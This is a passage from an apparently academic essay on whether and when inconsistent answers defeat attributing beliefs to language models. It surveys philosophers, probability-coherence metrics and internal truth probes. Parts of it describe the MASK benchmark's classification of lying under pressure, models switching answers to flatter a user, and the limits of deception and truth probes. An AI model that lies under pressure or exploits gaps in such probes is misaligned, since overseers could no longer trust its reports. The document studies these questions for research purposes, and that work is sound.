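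Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that take actions, since in plain conversation there is little difference between doing something and saying something. Suppose a user ends the role-play with the flat-earther, says she has a real yacht in Cape Town, and asks it to order fuel for a trip to Sydney. If it plans the voyage on a globe, it was probably pretending, or the request has changed its mind. If it instead orders far too much fuel because it used a flat map centred on the North Pole, which makes the trip look more than twice as long as it is, that is better evidence of belief than another claim that the Earth is flat. Even so, a model that was too obedient to drop the role might do the same. No single test settles the matter, but it would be hard to say a model was merely playing a part if it relied on the flat map when this conflicted with its other goals, and gave it up when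 shown good evidence.

### Dividing the believer too easily

You can defend any belief attribution against a contradiction by adding another believer. If a model says "south" and then "north", you can say that one believer gave the first answer and another gave the second. No evidence could count against an attribution defended this way, but it would also be useless, because the next answer might come from a different believer and so couldn't be predicted from the attribution.

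Under Dennett's test, a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data. Suppose a model answers the question "Is the Earth flat?" 100 times, giving 50 yeses and 50 noes in no particular order. Attributing the answers to a flat-earther and an astronomer taking turns doesn't shorten the description, because listing which of them spoke each time takes 100 bits, as many as listing the answers. If all the yeses come from conversations that begin with the flat-earther prompt, however, we can predict the answers from the prompts without a list.

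The prompt's effect on the answers doesn't show that there are two believers, because one believer playing two parts would also answer differently. Anyone who divides the model into two believers to remove a contradiction needs a reason that doesn't depend on that contradiction. Separate conversations provide such a reason, because information doesn't pass between them. If a user tells the model in one conversation that a bridge is closed, the model can't use this in another unless the service carries notes across. This barrier exists whether or not the conversations disagree, so a tester can treat them as separate believers before seeing any answers.

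A change of character might justify counting two believers within one conversation if it affected much more than the disputed claim. When the assistant becomes Aura, its values and its answers to many unrelated questions should change together, and researchers should be able to detect the change from the model's activations. They should also find the same pattern when Aura appears in other conversations. But Qwen drifted gradually, so there is no obvious point at which one believer replaced another. Beckmann and Butlin therefore look for regions that a model tends to settle into and does not easily leave. They find partial evidence for three: the assistant, Aura and a malicious character that can emerge when developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. They accept that without such regions, the case for one character that persists across conversations largely fails.

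A tester can check a proposed division by saying in advance where one believer ends and the next begins, then asking about matters she hasn't yet tested. One believer's answers should predict that believer's other answers better than they predict the next believer's, as Smolin and Wilder found with passages of reasoning. This result supports a division only if there is also a barrier or a change of character, because one person's answers before and after she changes her mind would also pass the test.

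Suppose a model says that Burundi is south of Rwanda and then, two replies later, in the same character and with the first answer still in its context, says that it is north. Neither the conversation nor the character has changed, so neither is a reason to attribute the answers to different believers. If the answers express beliefs at all, they belong to the same believer, which has either changed its mind or contradicted itself.

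## When does inconsistency defeat a belief attribution?

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times which country lies south of Rwanda, and it answers "Burundi" 60 times and "Tanzania" 40 times. Before the test, she might have claimed that the model has beliefs, that it believes Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that it is nearly certain of this. The answers are strong evidence against near-certainty. They also cast doubt on whether the model believes Burundi is south of Rwanda, though it may hold the belief weakly or have trouble retrieving it. They barely affect the claim that the model has beliefs, because it may answer questions about France and Spain consistently.

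Inconsistency defeats a belief attribution when it removes the justification for making it, even if the attribution is true. If Bob tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda and a minute later that it is north, she no longer has a good reason to say that he believes either, though he may still believe the first and have misspoken when he contradicted himself.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

| Kind | Example | What else could explain it |
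|---|---|---|
| Across rewordings | "Burundi" is south of Rwanda, but "Tanzania" is on its southern border | The model misread one question |
| Across framings | The model gives Jamie a 60 per cent chance of being the werewolf but refuses a favourable bet | Caution, or training against gambling |
| Between logically related answers | Vipers are vertebrates, but vipers have no brain | The model didn't make the inference |
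| Between word and deed | Two medicines interact, but the model schedules them together | The model didn't notice that the fact mattered |
| Over time | "South" at the start of a conversation, "north" at the end | New evidence, or chance in drawing tokens |

Rewordings are the simplest test, because the proposition stays the same and the model doesn't have to infer anything. With logically related answers, the tester has to judge how hard the inference is. It takes almost no reasoning to see that "south" and "north" conflict, but people can hold three beliefs for years without noticing that they can't all be true.

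Inconsistency over time may show only that a model never made a choice. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* has a model play a game like twenty questions, in which it secretly chooses a target and answers "yes" or "no" to the user's guesses. The target tends to shift from turn to turn. Unlike a human player, who remembers her choice, a model that hasn't written its choice down may never have made one. If the target is supposed to be an animal, the shift defeats the claim that the model had a particular animal in mind, but not the claim that it believes elephants are mammals.

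In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers give it no new information about the world, so its probabilities shouldn't move in any predictable direction, but they drift during the early repetitions. A tester who asks a question ten times in one conversation may therefore be changing what she is trying to measure.

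### The boy at the lemonade stand

Dennett's observer starts by assuming that a system is rational. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) thinks much of Dennett's account is nearly right but objects to its "infatuation with idealized rationality". His best-known example is a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass and gives a customer 11 cents change from a quarter instead of 13.

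We have no trouble understanding the boy. But a perfectly rational seller who knew the price, knew what the coins were worth and wanted to be honest would have given the right change. An observer who insists on rationality must therefore conclude that the boy lacked at least one of these ordinary beliefs or desires. Stich thinks it makes more sense to stop requiring rationality.

Dennett's reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves*, appeared in the same volume of the journal. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, apologise and hand over two more cents, because we think he believed he had given the right change, wants to be honest and can subtract 12 from 25. So the intentional stance works well just before and just after the slip. During the slip, the boy may have miscounted the coins, mistaken one for another or subtracted wrongly. If nothing else the boy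 does favours one of these explanations, Dennett sees no reason to think that one of them must state what the boy really believed at that moment. To explain the error, an observer has to switch to the design stance and ask how the boy's arithmetic went wrong.

This fits an example of Dennett's that Stich discusses. Two robots, Ruth and Sally, both act as a woman called Mary would. Ruth's internal workings match Mary's, but Sally runs a different program, so her delays and errors may differ from Mary's. Dennett attributes the same beliefs to all three, so he evidently doesn't expect a list of someone's beliefs to predict their errors.

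Dennett seems right about isolated slips. If a model that normally subtracts correctly writes once that 25 − 12 = 11, it would be odd to say it briefly believed this. But his reply works less well if the error recurs. A boy who gives every customer 11 cents' change, and defends it when challenged, has a false belief about the sum or the coins. Attributing that belief to him lets us predict how much change he will give the next customer.

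Stich's alternative also has trouble with language models. We find the boy easy to understand partly because we make the same mistakes. When a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name, our own experience gives us little idea of what it will get wrong next.

### In-between and fragmented belief

Both philosophers' examples involve someone who clearly has most of the relevant beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel is more interested in cases where there is no clear answer to whether someone believes something. Someone who is gradually forgetting an old acquaintance's surname may recall it in one conversation and not in another, and recognise it on a list but fail to produce it unaided. Eventually she no longer knows the name, but there need not be a precise moment when she stops knowing it. Schwitzgebel thinks that during the transition we should describe what she is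 disposed to do and not insist on a yes or no.

Schwitzgebel has applied the same approach to language models, using "belief*" for a kind of belief that doesn't require conscious experience. To believe* that p, a model must consistently say so when asked, often say it when it is relevant, rarely deny it and usually draw the obvious conclusions. He doesn't require perfect consistency, since people don't have it either. When he asked GPT-4 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it didn't stick to the correct answer, cobalt, so he denied that it believed* any of the candidates. But it rejected his suggestion that Nice is the capital of France, and it recommended other cities to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He concluded that it might believe* that Paris is the capital.

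On this view, the model that answers "Burundi" 60 times out of 100 may be an in-between case. An observer can report how it answers and under which conditions, and stop there. This is sensible if the answers vary without any pattern, but she can say something more informative if they vary with the wording of the question.

David Lewis reported that he used to think a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different parts of this picture on different occasions, never on all of it at once. He described his beliefs as divided into fragments, each consistent by itself. When he noticed the conflict, he put the fragments together and changed his mind.

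Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view. A person can be disposed to act on one set of beliefs in some situations and on another set elsewhere, so she can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q". Part of reasoning is bringing these sets together.

Fragmentation suits a model that developers have edited to say that Paris is the capital of England, but that still answers "London" when asked for England's capital. An observer can say that the model relies on one fragment when a question mentions Paris and another when it mentions England, and can then predict that it will answer "England" to a new question about which country Paris is the capital of. As with dividing the believer, the observer has to specify in advance which questions will draw on which fragment.

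Lewis's example also suggests a test, since he corrected his beliefs once he considered them together. We can show a model both of its answers side by side. If it corrects one and uses the correction from then on, it previously resembled someone with fragmented beliefs. If it still accepts both answers, fragmentation doesn't excuse the inconsistency.

### Do norms of coherence apply to a model?

Inconsistency is a fault only in something that the norms of rationality apply to. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because she violates those norms. They don't apply to a toaster, so it isn't irrational for having no consistent view of the world. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call such a thing *arational*.

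Hofweber and colleagues decide whether a language model has beliefs by asking what its internal states are supposed to do. A false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you aren't. If a model is trained only to predict text, its states are supposed to help it do that, and a false state can help perfectly well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model doesn't generally have beliefs, even if it contains an accurate representation of the world. The model also isn't required to be coherent, because the text it is supposed to learn contains contradictions.

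They think further training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, truth becomes part of what its states are for. The states can then be beliefs, and contradictory ones are defective because they can't all be true. Selecting training text for its truth, or connecting the model to the world through a camera, might have the same effect.

They extend this to degrees of belief with a theorem by James Joyce. One can measure how far a set of degrees of belief is from the truth by adding up the squares of the errors. Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. If it rains, its score is

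(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52,

and it gets the same score if it stays dry. With 0.5 for each, it would score 0.50 either way. Joyce proved that for every set of degrees of belief that breaks the laws of probability, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens. A system that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

But a truthful assistant has usually learned first from incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that an inconsistent answer might then be a failure of rationality or an accurate reproduction of that text. To tell which, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text whose coherence they control. Hofweber and colleagues report that in a companion study of this kind, the model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was.

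Interpretationists will doubt that a model's purpose matters this much. If attributing beliefs to a purely pre-trained model predicted its behaviour well, Dennett would count it as a believer whatever its developers trained it to do. Rewards for truthfulness also depend on what human raters think is true, as Hofweber and colleagues admit. Still, their distinction clarifies what inconsistency can show. A model to which the norms don't apply has no beliefs to attribute, so its contradictions aren't irrational. When the norms do apply, a contradiction is a fault, but believers often have it, so it doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the belief.

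### Measuring consistency

In an early study, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested models with about 100 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than many later models have. When they reworded a question, the models gave the same answer less than 70 per cent of the time. The models were only partly consistent across logically related claims, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". The researchers also edited the models' weights to change single answers and recorded which other answers changed. Many of the connections this revealed between answers made no sense. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent".

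In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked four models for the probabilities of related events and combined the answers in sums that must equal zero if the answers are coherent. The sums often differed from zero, in much the same ways as they do for people. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of intermediate probability, as people's do.

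However, incoherent reports can come from coherent degrees of belief. Suppose a model's degree of belief in rain is 0.5, made up of 0.2 for rain with wind and 0.3 for rain without. Suppose also that its reports are skewed towards the middle, so that it reports a degree of belief p as 0.1 + 0.8p on average. Its average reports will be 0.5 for rain, but 0.26 and 0.34 for the two parts, which add up to 0.6. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states that when reports are incoherent, either the beliefs break the laws of probability or the method of measuring them distorts them. Yamin and colleagues add that an agent can truthfully report beliefs that aren't fully coherent.

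It also matters how large the incoherence is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures it by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting at the model's stated probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability of event i, bᵢ the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if not, the measure is

max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

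Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. A bettor sells it two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. She receives $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, so she is guaranteed a profit of 20 cents. Counting each ticket's $1 payout as its stake, that is 10 cents per dollar staked. If the model had assigned 0.6 and 0.41, she could guarantee only half a cent per dollar. It would be unreasonable to give up a belief attribution over an inconsistency that small, since hardly anyone's probabilities are that exact.

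More recent results suggest that incoherence is often local. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven leading models obeyed the law of total probability, by which the chance of an event must equal the average of its chances under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. The most coherent model did about 4.5 times better than the least coherent. Persistent incoherence was limited to particular questions, was unrelated to how long a model reasoned, and was a sign that the model's answer was wrong. This counts against specific claims about how strongly a model believes something, but much less against the claim that it has beliefs. Larger models also seem to be more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that they break various laws of logic and probability less often than smaller models.

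Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, examined how models revise their probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of having a disease, and says that a test is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy ones. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result should raise its probability to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

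Chen and colleagues call a model's departure from such a result the information processing gap. They compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Models made nearly perfect revisions with some of these methods but seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb with others.

The rules of thumb often performed better than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models represent real-world probabilities inaccurately. If the test in the example is really positive for 22.5 per cent of healthy people, the right answer is 50 per cent, so a model that said 50 would be correct but inconsistent with its own figures. The inconsistency wouldn't show which of the model's numbers fails to reflect what it believes.

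### How MASK decides that a model has no belief

Honesty tests need a rule for telling when an inconsistent model has no belief to lie about. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, then asks about the same matter three times neutrally. For yes-or-no propositions, it adds two indirect questions about related details. Another language model works out which answer, if any, each reply commits the tested model to. If the neutral answers conflict, or the tested model doesn't know, the benchmark records "no belief" and doesn't count the statement made under pressure as a lie.

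They count a conflict between the neutral answers and the answer under pressure as lying, not as evidence against the belief. This has some support, because when they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statement, its admissions and denials of lying agreed with their classification in 83.6 per cent of cases. They also found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

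The rule is strict because all five answers must match. If a model has a belief but contradicts it in one answer out of ten, with independent errors, it will give five matching answers with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so MASK would record "no belief" for about 41 per cent of such beliefs. A model that guesses at random between yes and no will match on all five with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6 per cent. For a benchmark used to identify lying, it makes sense to miss many real beliefs to avoid attributing a few that the model doesn't have. But "no belief" then means that judgement has been withheld, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding that the model has no view.

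The strictness also affects the honesty scores. Ren and colleagues define honesty as one minus the proportion of lies, so a model can't lose points on questions where it contradicts itself. They therefore exclude inconsistent cases from some analyses.

Repeating a question three times mainly tests for sampling noise. A model that had only memorised a sentence, or one that always said yes, would pass. The two indirect questions are more informative. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) develops this idea by asking about a set of neighbouring facts and estimating the odds that a model's answer belongs to a structured body of belief rather than an isolated association.

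### An illustration with ten rewordings

We can calculate how strongly a set of answers favours belief over guessing. Suppose that a believer gives the answer that fits its belief 90 per cent of the time, a guesser gives it 50 per cent of the time, and a tester asks a yes-or-no question in ten independent rewordings. These numbers are invented for illustration. Each answer that fits the belief multiplies the odds in favour of belief by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each answer that doesn't multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If k of the ten answers fit, the total factor is

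1.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

Nine fitting answers out of ten favour belief over guessing by about 40 to 1, and eight do so by about 4 to 1. Seven favour guessing by 2 to 1, and six by about 18 to 1, even though most of the answers still fit the belief. The tester should multiply these figures by the odds she would have given before the test. If she already had good evidence from the model's route planning that it believed Burundi was south of Rwanda, six fitting answers might not change her mind.

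Real rewordings aren't independent. "Is Burundi south of Rwanda?" and "Does Burundi lie to the south of Rwanda?" share nearly all their words, so whatever produces the first answer will probably produce the second. Ten such questions might provide only as much information as three independent ones. In that case, the tester can make a rough correction by raising each figure to the power 3/10, so that 40 to 1 becomes about 3 to 1, and 18 to 1 becomes about 2.4 to 1.

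Dependence can even reverse the verdict. Suppose all four misses came from questions containing "not", which the model tends to misread. They would then be one fault that showed up four times. If the tester counts them as one miss and the other six answers as independent, the factor is 1.8⁶ × 0.2, or about 7 to 1 in favour of belief. She can guard against dependence by varying the grammar, mixing questions whose right answer is yes with ones whose right answer is no, and adding tasks that don't ask about the proposition at all.

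### The conditions of defeat

A reasonable rule is that inconsistency defeats the attribution of a belief in p when all of these conditions hold:

- The conflicting answers or actions concern the same proposition.
- They belong to the same believer.
- No instruction, role, sampling noise or difficulty explains the conflict.
- The conflict persists after someone points it out.
- A rival description predicts the model's behaviour better than the belief does.

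Imagine a case that meets them all. A nurse asks an assistant whether it is dangerous to take medicines A and B together, and it says yes. She asks whether it is safe, and it also says yes. Both answers come from one conversation, with no special instructions, and it gives them nearly every time she tries. The questions name the medicines, so there is nothing to work out. When she points out the conflict, the assistant apologises and says that the combination is dangerous, but two questions later it again agrees that it is safe. She then writes 100 new questions and tasks. The hypothesis that the model believes A and B interact predicts 52 of the results, while the hypothesis that it agrees with whatever the question suggests predicts 94. She has no reason left to say that the model believes either that the medicines interact or that they don't.

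In a variant of this case, the conflict is only apparent. The assistant says it is dangerous to take medicines A and B together at breakfast but safe to take one at breakfast and the other at bedtime. These are different propositions, and anyone who believes that the medicines interact only when taken within four hours of each other should accept both.

Or suppose that the two answers come from separate conversations, and that in one of them the nurse has supplied a new leaflet that says the combination is safe. The model has the leaflet in only one conversation, so the two answers needn't belong to one believer. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explicitly assumes a single believer when it applies checks of coherence to judgements that an observer attributes to one agent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests how much this assumption matters by asking for the same set of probabilities in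 separate conversations and then together in one.

Several explanations could make the wrong answer compatible with the belief. The hospital may have told the assistant to describe every approved combination as safe, or the nurse may have asked it to play a careless pharmacist in a training exercise. The wrong answer may have appeared in only 3 of 100 attempts, as one would expect from a believer that occasionally makes mistakes. Or the nurse may have used brand names, so that the assistant had to work out which tablets contained B. The tester can check each explanation by removing the instruction or role, repeating the question, or saying which tablets contain B.

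In another version, the assistant gives both answers once, and when the nurse points this out, it explains that it misread "safe" as "unsafe". It then gets the next 40 questions right, including schedules that don't mention an interaction. Like the boy handing over his two cents, the assistant acts on its correction. An apology alone wouldn't have been enough, because many assistants apologise whether or not they were wrong. The later answers are evidence of what the assistant believes now, but the nurse's remark might have taught it something. To find out what it believed before, she could give it the same schedules in a new conversation without the remark.

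Finally, suppose that the conflict persists but no rival explanation does better. The assistant treats A and B as interacting in 80 of 100 varied tasks, and its 20 failures are scattered across wordings, subjects and users. A tendency to agree, a memorised sentence and guessing each predict fewer of these results. The observer should keep the attribution but weaken it and expect more misses, just as someone does when they see the bars in one of Dennett's speckled frames.

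An attribution that predicts worse than its rival has already failed by Dennett's standard, but the other conditions still matter because they help make the comparison fair. If the tester mistakes obedience for denial, or pools the answers of two believers, she will count the wrong things as misses, and the rival may predict better only because of her error. Pointing out the conflict is the least essential condition. An observer who has only an old transcript can't do it and may still have strong evidence against the belief, though she should be less confident in her conclusion.

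When inconsistency defeats a belief attribution, the description that replaces it may be a narrower attribution. We might start by saying that the assistant believes the medicines interact. If it calls the combination dangerous whenever someone asks about it but ignores the interaction in every schedule, the best description may be that it has this belief only when a question brings the subject up.

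The nurse would need far more than conflicting answers about one pair of medicines to defeat the claim that a model has any beliefs. The conflicts would have to recur across most subjects, and descriptions that mention no beliefs would have to predict the model's behaviour better nearly everywhere. The small models that Hase and colleagues tested may have come close to this. If a model contradicts itself about A and B but reliably spots a hundred other interactions, the evidence supports saying that it has beliefs, and the contradiction stands out because its other answers are steady.

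## Can a model's internal states settle what behaviour leaves open?

Suppose a hospital uses two AI assistants. Both say that medicines A and B interact, and both keep them at least four hours apart in every schedule a tester requests. The first learned from medical texts that the medicines interact. The second learned that the evidence is weak, but its developers trained it to treat them as interacting as a precaution. So the first believes that the medicines interact, while the second only acts as if they do. Further tests might distinguish the assistants, but nobody can run every test, so the tester may want to examine their internal states.

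An interpretationist doesn't need internal states to settle what a model believes. Activations are useful evidence for her if they help predict what an assistant will do in a situation she hasn't tried. But if two assistants would act alike in every possible situation, she would say that they believe the same things. A representationalist thinks their beliefs could still differ, just as Block's look-up machine differs from a thinker that behaves the same way. For him, the internal state decides the matter, provided that researchers can find it and tell what it is.

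### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They look for such representations because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on language models. An economist can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money, and money may not motivate it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number in a model's computation. Models now carry out long tasks with tools, which gives researchers more behaviour to study than they had in 2024, but access to the computation is still an advantage.

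Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses when generating text. They propose four criteria, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be right about most things the model should know. Researchers can test this with settled facts, such as Paris being in France, but not with claims about free will or Keynesian economics. But settled facts are usually also widely believed and easy to check online, so a state that tracked either of those properties rather than truth would pass.

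Coherence requires the state to give a sentence and its negation opposite values, and to give two wordings of the same claim the same value. This consistency must extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the number must be even or odd, so a coherent state would give those two claims opposite values. However, a state that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would also be fully coherent.

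Uniformity requires that the same way of reading a model's internal state work for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic, because without it researchers couldn't read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. They allow that a model might track truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense. Failing this criterion is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the others.

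Use requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output, as a believer relies on a belief. Suppose it is raining and a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then alter the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it represents the claim as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state was guiding its advice. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state may have had no effect on the advice, or the model may have another way to reach the answer.

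Testing whether a model uses a representation is easier for grammar than for belief. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goals, because true beliefs can help an honest model inform people or a deceptive model mislead them. Researchers therefore have to know what the model is trying to do and how it behaves in tasks where the belief matters, so even a representationalist who adopts this criterion needs behavioural evidence.

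### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers collect thousands of statements and label each one true or false. They run the statements through the model and record its activations at one layer, usually for the last word. A model passes information only from earlier words to later ones, so the last word's activations are the only ones that can reflect the whole statement. They form a vector h, typically thousands of numbers long. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

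p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. For example, if h had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and training had produced weights of 2 and −1 with b = 0, then w·h would be 2.5 and p would be 0.92. Researchers then apply the finished probe to new statements, giving it only the model's activations.

A probe can be accurate without revealing what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who makes excellent forecasts of share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

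The same paper found that the probes of the time failed on negated sentences. Azaria and Mitchell had used 6,084 statements about six subjects, training probes on all but one subject and testing them on the one left out. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30B, using three of its last layers and probes slightly more complex than linear ones. The probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they got only 37 to 41 per cent right, when guessing would have got about half. A probe that ignored the "not" would have scored about 18 per cent, so these probes were tracking neither truth nor the sentence without its negation. When the researchers added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, the score on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

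They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, by minimising

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term of the loss is small if the two values add up to about 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. But a probe that gave 0.97 to every affirmative sentence and 0.03 to every negated one would have a loss of only 0.0009, whatever the sentences were about. The probes at the last layer did nearly this, giving affirmative sentences 0.97 on average and negated ones 0.04, and they were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time across training runs.

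### Do newer probes generalise?

Findings conflict on how well truth probes generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well across logical transformations and question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task usually transferred poorly to others, and that most pairs of probes relied on quite different directions (lists of weights w).

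*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can contain both general and specialised truth directions. The experiments mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and covered five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This is clear progress since 2023, but it also means the probes treat "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" much like a fact about boiling water. People also call both sentences true, but a probe like this can't show which one the model takes to describe the real world.

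The probes failed when the conversation gave the model a reason to say something else. In one test, the model answered a science question, then saw it again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at picking out these lies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as the lies. A probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 on that test and a probe for honesty near 1.

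The first failure is hard to interpret, because someone's doctorate in mathematics is evidence about a mathematical question. In some of these cases the model may have changed its mind, and a probe that marked the new answer as true would then be right. A tester could check whether the model was persuaded or was flattering the user by asking it to use the answer in a later calculation that the user won't see.

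When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one, so a general direction exists. To check whether the model uses it, they shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model along various directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong one. Most of the specialised directions raised this ratio, by an average of about 5 per cent, but the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent.

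The general direction is therefore fairly uniform but doesn't seem to be used, while the specialised ones show some sign of use but aren't uniform. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may build the general direction by combining specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones affect what the model writes. If so, the general probe resembles the nephew's forecasts. The evidence is limited because the effects are small and the factual questions didn't test agreement with users, which the general direction also reflects.

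Further training can also make an existing probe less reliable. In the 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the switched answers before the model was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that earlier work found similar limits in deception probes, which performed strongly in several settings but weren't yet robust.

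### Reading words from the middle of a computation

A truth probe can find only the property that researchers trained it to find. The Jacobian lens instead lists words that a model is inclined to output, including words that never appear in its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the lens and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models.

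At each layer, a model has a vector h for every token. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector by a matrix W to get a score for each word it could produce next. The lens estimates what an earlier vector would contribute to those scores. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in h at layer ℓ would change the final vectors at that position and later ones. They average the result over many positions and 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix J for the layer. The reading is then

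lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are the reading. Averaging matters because it picks out what a vector generally disposes the model to say, and not just its effect in one text.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the computation than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model finds the animal first and then uses it to find the number,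 rather than that the "spider" vector simply contains some "8".

### Does a workspace make information available everywhere?

Gurnee and colleagues compare these word-like states to a global workspace, a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. The states account for less than a tenth of the variation in a model's activations, and typically about 25 are active at a time.

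The researchers tested whether many processes can use the same state by replacing the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. This changed all three answers to China's. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer the most likely one, and 101 did so at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may handle small numbers differently, or the lens may represent them badly.

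Another experiment shows that a state can be present during a task that doesn't use it. Claude read passages in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked, it then said the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks.

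In another test, Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where Claude broke its lines.

So information in the workspace is available for reports and for many new inferences, but not for everything the model does. This is close to Stich's distinction between beliefs and the states beneath them. When Claude reports the passage's language or reasons from it, that information is accessible and connects to a wide range of inferences, as Stich expects of a belief. The line width Claude uses to place line breaks is more like a speaker's stored rule of grammar, except that a question can bring it into the workspace.

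But the workspace isn't a list of beliefs. The lens identifies only concepts, so "Burundi" could be active whether the model places it north or south of Rwanda. After the swap, a model answers "Beijing" because it is now answering about China, not because it has come to believe that Beijing is the capital of France. About 25 active words also can't contain everything a model believes. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a model can recall simple facts without this workspace, so a fact's absence from the lens is poor evidence that the model doesn't believe it.

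### The case for starting with behaviour

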